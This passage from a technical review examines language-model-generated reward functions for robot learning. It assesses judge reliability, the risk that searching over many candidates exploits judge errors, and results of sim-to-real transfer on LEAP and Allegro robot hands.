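To check LEARN-Opt's choices, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of candidate results from the running and cabinet tasks and compared its pick in each set with the candidate that scored highest on a measure written by people. They show the share of matching picks only in a plot, but report that it rose as they added analysers, with no significant gain beyond three, and fell when each analyser used more measures. Agreement on the top pick is an incomplete test, because choosing a candidate that is almost as good counts as an error, just like choosing a useless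 one.

Another experiment shows the effect of these errors more directly. Cardenoso and Caarls replaced LEARN-Opt's own measures with the human-written ones and repeated the searches. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the results across ten searches, with final policies trained on new seeds.

| Task and measure | Simulator's original reward | LEARN-Opt, own measures | LEARN-Opt, human-written measure |
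|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 ± 2.50 | 7.01 ± 0.41 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 ± 0.52 | 4.53 ± 0.33 |
| Cabinet: share of time the drawer is open | 0.36 | 0.15 ± 0.18 | 0.16 ± 0.22 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 ± 0.49 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 ± 1.20 | 6.88 ± 3.40 |

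The human-written measure helped a lot on the four-legged robot and the quadcopter, where both averages improved by about two standard errors and the results varied much less between searches. With its own measures, LEARN-Opt probably chose good candidates in some searches and bad ones in others. The human-written measure barely helped on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, so poor choices between candidates were probably not the main problem there.

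The best of the ten searches looked about as good with LEARN-Opt's own measures as with the human-written one. For the four-legged robot, the best reward reached a speed of 8.07 with LEARN-Opt's measures and 7.49 with the human-written one. But Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-written measure to pick the best search in both cases. A user with no trusted score would have to rely on LEARN-Opt's own analysers or look at the policies, so the average of the ten searches is a better guide to what they can expect.

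These tasks are also easy to measure. "Run forward as fast as possible" translates almost directly into a formula, but a model asked to measure pouring would have to decide whether to check the spout, the tilt or the water.

### When the search rewards the judge's mistakes

Searching over many candidates makes a judge's errors more harmful, especially on hard tasks. Suppose 1% of candidates solve a task, and the judge gives full marks to all of them and to 5% of the failures. About 6% of candidates then get full marks, and 83% of those are failures, so a search that picks one of them at random will usually pick a reward that does not work.

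Retraining with new seeds corrects for a lucky training run, but not for a judge's repeated errors. If the judge scores leaning on a box as pushing it, it will probably do the same for the next policy that leans. Later rounds can then build on that behaviour because it keeps getting high scores.

RDA creates another risk by showing its judge the values of the reward terms. In the charger example, GPT-5 cited a grasp reward of 1 as evidence that the gripper had grasped the charger. That is reasonable if the term is correct. But Eureka's first ShadowHand reward was close to zero for some perfectly aligned cubes, and a judge that relied on such values could repeat the reward's error instead of detecting it.

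The available results show some benefit from a model judge despite these risks. In tests on the charger and package tasks, Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Adding image analysis raised the average success rate from 0.55 to 0.83 and the alignment rate from 0.35 to 0.82. The benchmarks' coded tests determine success, so the higher success rate cannot come from GPT-4.1 scoring too generously.

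Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight also raised success on these tasks from 0.20 to 1.00. If the search had mainly been exploiting the judge's errors, success should have levelled off or fallen. This evidence covers only two tasks and at most 40 candidates per search, and the coded success bonus in the rewards may have kept the policies working toward the task. There seems to be no experiment that removes the coded test entirely, searches over hundreds of candidates and has people rate the results.

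### Could these methods work for robot hands?

None of these experiments tested dexterous manipulation. The humanoid in the RDA experiments has hands, but its tasks mostly require moving the whole body.

Hand manipulation may be harder for a model to judge. In the ShadowHand example printed in the Eureka paper, an average episode near the end of training lasted 434 steps, and the policy reached about nine targets in a row. Twenty evenly spaced images, the number RDA uses, would show the cube about twice per target. From these, the judge would have to tell whether the cube was within six degrees of the right orientation, often with fingers blocking the view.

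Measures calculated from the simulator's state avoid this problem because the state contains the cube's exact orientation, but they can still miss whatever the recorded data leave out. On Kettle, a language model could write a measure that checks the tilt as well as the position of the spout, but it couldn't check whether any water reached the bucket unless someone first recorded where the simulated water goes.

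## Do generated rewards work on real robot hands?

Generated rewards have worked on two real robot hands in two studies. On average, policies trained on generated rewards turned objects further than policies trained on human-written ones. But the studies tested only four generated rewards in total and covered one skill, turning an object with the fingers of one hand.

### Why can a winning reward fail on hardware?

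PPO reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that only works because the simulator is wrong. Contact is especially hard to simulate. *LAMP* (2026) attributes this to the abrupt, chaotic forces that arise when several fingers touch an object, along with small-scale friction and soft materials. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds the limits of touch sensors and motor models.

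*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its simulator sometimes mistakenly measured extreme rotation speeds for a cube in a robot hand. A reward that kept growing with speed could have taught the policy to trigger this error.

A policy can also score well by straining its motors, and Eureka's search favours rewards that penalise this strain only if the penalty raises the task score. Ma and colleagues saw this problem on a four-legged robot rather than a hand. In simulation, plain Eureka's policy ran at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.70 for a policy whose reward came from a prompt asking for steady, smooth movement. On the real robot, plain Eureka's policy fell at the starting line, while the other policy ran at 1.21 metres per second.

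A real robot also lacks the exact object positions that a simulator provides. The reward function can still use these positions because it runs only during training, but the policy cannot.

**Domain randomization** compensates for inaccurate simulator physics by varying the physics during training. Each simulated robot gets its own values for parameters such as friction, object mass and joint stiffness, drawn from set ranges, and PPO learns a policy that does well on average across them. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the real robot's values, but can make the task too hard to learn.

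**Teacher–student training** compensates for sensors the real robot lacks. A teacher policy first learns the task in simulation with full information. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real robot can sense. The reward trains only the teacher, so the student can still perform poorly when the reward is good.

### DrEureka and the LEAP Hand

DrEureka extends Eureka to real robots in three steps:

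1. People add safety instructions to the prompt, and Eureka searches for a reward as usual.
2. DrEureka tests the resulting policy in simulation while changing one physical parameter at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still does the task.
3. GPT-4 receives these ranges, decides which parameters to randomize and chooses a range for each. It does this 16 times, and PPO trains new policies with each configuration.

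The second step was essential on the four-legged robot. Without the measured ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously. The step seems to have done little on the hand. GPT-4 received the full ranges tested for the hand's friction and stiffness and for the cube's mass, which included a cube more than 20 times as heavy as the real one. GPT-4 narrowed the mass to between 40 and 50 grams, but its prompt had already given the measured mass of 46 grams.

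The experiment used a LEAP Hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers and a thumb. The policy received only current and past joint angles, so it had no direct measurement of the cube. Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with the reward and randomization that the hand's developers had designed. They trained three policies per configuration, 48 in total for DrEureka, and measured how far each turned the cube in 20 seconds. They do not report how many trials they ran per policy.

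| Configuration | Rotation (radians) | Time before dropping the cube (seconds, maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |

The paper describes the best result as nearly 300% more rotation than the human design, but 9.39 is 2.9 times 3.24, or 190% more. Much of this lead may come from picking the best of 16 after the real trials. Suppose all 16 configurations were equally good, and each average came from three independent runs with a standard deviation of 3.55. The best would then average about

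4.67 + 1.77 × 3.55 / √3 = 8.3 radians

through luck alone.

The average over all 16 configurations is a better measure of DrEureka's performance, because Ma and colleagues could not identify the best one in simulation. That average is 44% above the human design, but with one run per policy, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. DrEureka's policies also dropped the cube in some trials, while those from the human design never did.

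### How much did the language model design?

The printed rewards for the cube are surprisingly similar. In the table, ω is the cube's rotation speed in radians per second.

| Term | Human reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.25 · ω, with ω limited to ±0.25 | ω up to 0.25, then 1.25 − exp(0.25 − ω) |
| Cube's linear speed | −0.3 × speed | −3 × speed |
| Fingers' distance from their starting position | −0.1 × distance | −0.2 × distance |
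| Dropping the cube | −10 | −5 |
| Motor torque | −0.1 × sum of squares | None |
| Mechanical work | −1 × work | None |

All four ideas in the generated reward appear in the prompt, which specifies rotation at around 0.25 radians per second, near-zero linear speed, a cube that stays in the hand, and a penalty for fingers that move far from their starting position. People supplied these ideas, and GPT-4 mainly chose the formulas and weights.

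GPT-4's reward keeps growing with rotation speed above 0.25 radians per second, which may explain some of the result. The human reward stops growing at that speed, which amounts to 5 radians in 20 seconds. At the best configuration's average speed, the generated reward's rotation term is 79% higher than at 0.25. The final test counted total rotation, so it favoured the reward that encouraged more speed. The reward and the randomization also changed together, so the hand experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

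### Text2Touch and the Allegro Hand

*Text2Touch* compares human and generated rewards more cleanly, using the same training and transfer procedure for both. The robot was an Allegro Hand with TacTip sensors, soft fingertips that measure contact optically. It had to hold an object off the palm and rotate it about one of three axes, with the palm facing up or down.

The search needed two changes to Eureka's prompt. The prompt had to let the language model scale the success bonus and the penalty for ending an episode early, and it had to list every variable with its type. The simulator exposed more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and models often used the wrong types or wrote invalid code. Without the list, three of the five models tested never produced a working reward. The other two, Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1, did about as well without it.

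For each combination of model and prompt, the researchers ran five searches of 20 rewards. They trained a policy on each reward for 150 million steps, then trained new policies from scratch on the best reward, five times, for 8 billion steps each. The short runs are less than 2% as long as the final ones, so the search may have missed rewards whose policies improve slowly at first.

The human-written reward came from AnyRotate, an earlier project that involved five of the paper's six authors. The paper calls this reward carefully tuned but doesn't report how many versions were tried. The training settings also came from AnyRotate, which probably favoured the human-written reward, but the generated rewards had the advantage of being selected from 100 candidates per model and prompt.

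The table compares average results for teachers in simulation and students on the real hand. Episodes lasted up to 30 seconds.

| Reward | Simulation: full rotations | Simulation: seconds before ending | Real hand: full rotations | Real hand: seconds before ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.73 | 26.8 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.20 | 23.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 5.29 | 23.8 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
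| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.12 | 22.4 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

The real trials covered ten household objects, three axes and two palm directions, which makes 60 combinations per policy and at least 240 trials overall. The results table has no repeat counts or error bars. Each reward had only one student policy, so a different training seed could change the ranking of the rewards.

The generated rewards' lead over the human reward also varied across the six settings. They did best with the palm up and the object turning about the vertical axis, with 2.12 to 2.45 rotations against the human reward's 1.42. Without that setting, GPT-4o's reward averages 0.96 rotations and the human reward averages 0.91. GPT-4o's reward beat the human reward in three settings, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's each beat it in four. If the settings are treated as independent measurements, the three rewards' leads are 0.9, 2.1 and 1.6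 standard errors, respectively.

In simulation, policies trained on the generated rewards turned objects faster but failed sooner than those trained on the human reward. On the real hand, they held objects longer than the human-reward policies did. The researchers suggest that the simulator's rigid contacts produced abrupt touch signals that made fast policies fail, while the smoother signals from real fingertips let these policies detect a slipping object and regrasp it. This explanation is plausible but untested. Running the same policies in a simulator with soft fingertips could test it.

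As with DrEureka, the two kinds of reward encouraged different behavior. AnyRotate's reward penalizes rotation above a set speed, while the best generated rewards have no such limit. This difference cannot fully explain the hardware result, because the policies trained with the generated rewards also held the object for longer. None of the five best generated rewards penalizes motor torque or mechanical work, so the explicit safety terms needed on the four-legged robot may not be necessary for every hand task.

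### Are the generated rewards easier to read?

*Text2Touch* describes the generated rewards as "an order of magnitude shorter and simpler" than the human-written one. The best reward from each of five models has 24 to 43 lines and uses 5 to 12 variables. The human-written reward has 111 lines, making it about 2.6 to 4.6 times as long, and uses 66 variables.

Part of the difference comes from how the code is organized. The human function also determines when episodes end, counts successes and returns statistics. It takes 18 weights as inputs, whereas the generated functions have their weights written into the code. The generated functions receive the success bonus and early-ending penalty ready-made, but the human function has to check when each applies. Even so, GPT-4o's reward is simpler. It has four terms, while the human reward adds up 15 weighted terms before any bonuses and penalties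 for contact or success.

GPT-4o's reward code is short but contains an error. Its orientation term is supposed to measure the remaining rotation between the object and its target, but the code takes the length of a quaternion, which is always 1 for a rotation. The term therefore always equals 0.3 · exp(−3), or about 0.015, and gives the policy no information about orientation.

The policy probably learned to rotate the object from the success bonus, which GPT-4o multiplied by 25. Each target required only a small further rotation, so successes came often enough to guide learning. Training a policy with only the success bonus and a contact term would show how much the other terms contribute.

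### Does the simulated ranking predict the real one?

*Text2Touch* compares rewards from eight language models in simulation and tests those from three of the models on the real hand. The table shows the best teacher's rotations per episode and the students' averages on unfamiliar objects.

| Reward | Teacher | Student, heavier objects | Student, new shapes | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.49 | 3.30 | 2.59 | Not tested |
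| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 5.48 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 3.13 | 2.49 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5.42 | 3.02 | 2.50 | Not tested |
| o1 | 5.41 | 3.20 | 2.66 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 5.38 | 3.25 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| Mistral-Large | 5.33 | 3.14 | 2.50 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 3.32 | 2.47 | 1.37 |
| Human | 4.92 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 0.99 |

The human-written reward comes last in every column, so simulation predicted that the three generated rewards would beat it on hardware, but not how those three would rank. DeepSeek-R1's reward has the lowest teacher score of the eight but the best result on the real hand.

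The simulated scores are too close to rank the models. The eight teachers differ by at most 4%. The paper also reports two different results for GPT-4o's student with heavier objects, 3.13 rotations in one table and 3.35 in another, and that gap is more than half the spread between the eight models.

Other studies have found similar problems, though they did not compare generated rewards. *DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for transferring policies from simulation to an Allegro Hand on a robot arm. In simulation, hand-tuned randomization averaged 73.7% success across six tasks, and automatically adjusted randomization averaged 73.4%. On the real robot, they averaged 45.2% and 54.2%. In four of the six tasks, the method that did better in simulation did worse on the real robot.

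*One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) reports that rewards for contact had little effect in simulation but were critical for success on a real robot. Eureka selects rewards by how well they perform in simulation, so its search would do little to favor such a term.

An easy precaution is to test several of the best policies instead of just one. *HuGo* (2026) did this with a humanoid robot, though its language model wrote control code directly instead of rewards. For each of two tasks, the researchers ran the three policies with the highest simulated success 15 times each. The best policy succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to the simulated rates, but some of the other policies did noticeably worse than in simulation.

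### How many hands and tasks have researchers tested?

The direct evidence comes from one generated reward on the LEAP Hand and three on the Allegro Hand. Both hands have four digits and 16 controllable joints, and the task in both cases was to rotate objects in place. There seem to be no real-robot tests of policies trained on generated rewards for the 20 two-handed tasks or for the Shadow Hand. Eureka's pen spinning took place only in simulation.

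No 2026 study seems to report a new result on a real robot hand with rewards that a language model clearly wrote. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey from November, still cites Eureka and DrEureka as its examples of automated reward design.

Zeng and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They ran 50 real trials per task for each of three seeds, judged by two evaluators who did not know which method they were seeing. They reran DrEureka's method of choosing randomization ranges, which reached 61.8% success at rotating a cube in the hand, compared with 32.1% for hand-tuned ranges and 71.2% for their own system. This supports letting a language model choose the ranges, but Zeng and colleagues do not say that a language model wrote any of the rewards.

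Tests on real hands also take a lot of human work. In the *Text2Touch* experiments, a person had to put dropped objects back in the hand. *Text2Touch* tested fewer hand orientations than *AnyRotate* did so that it could compare more rewards.
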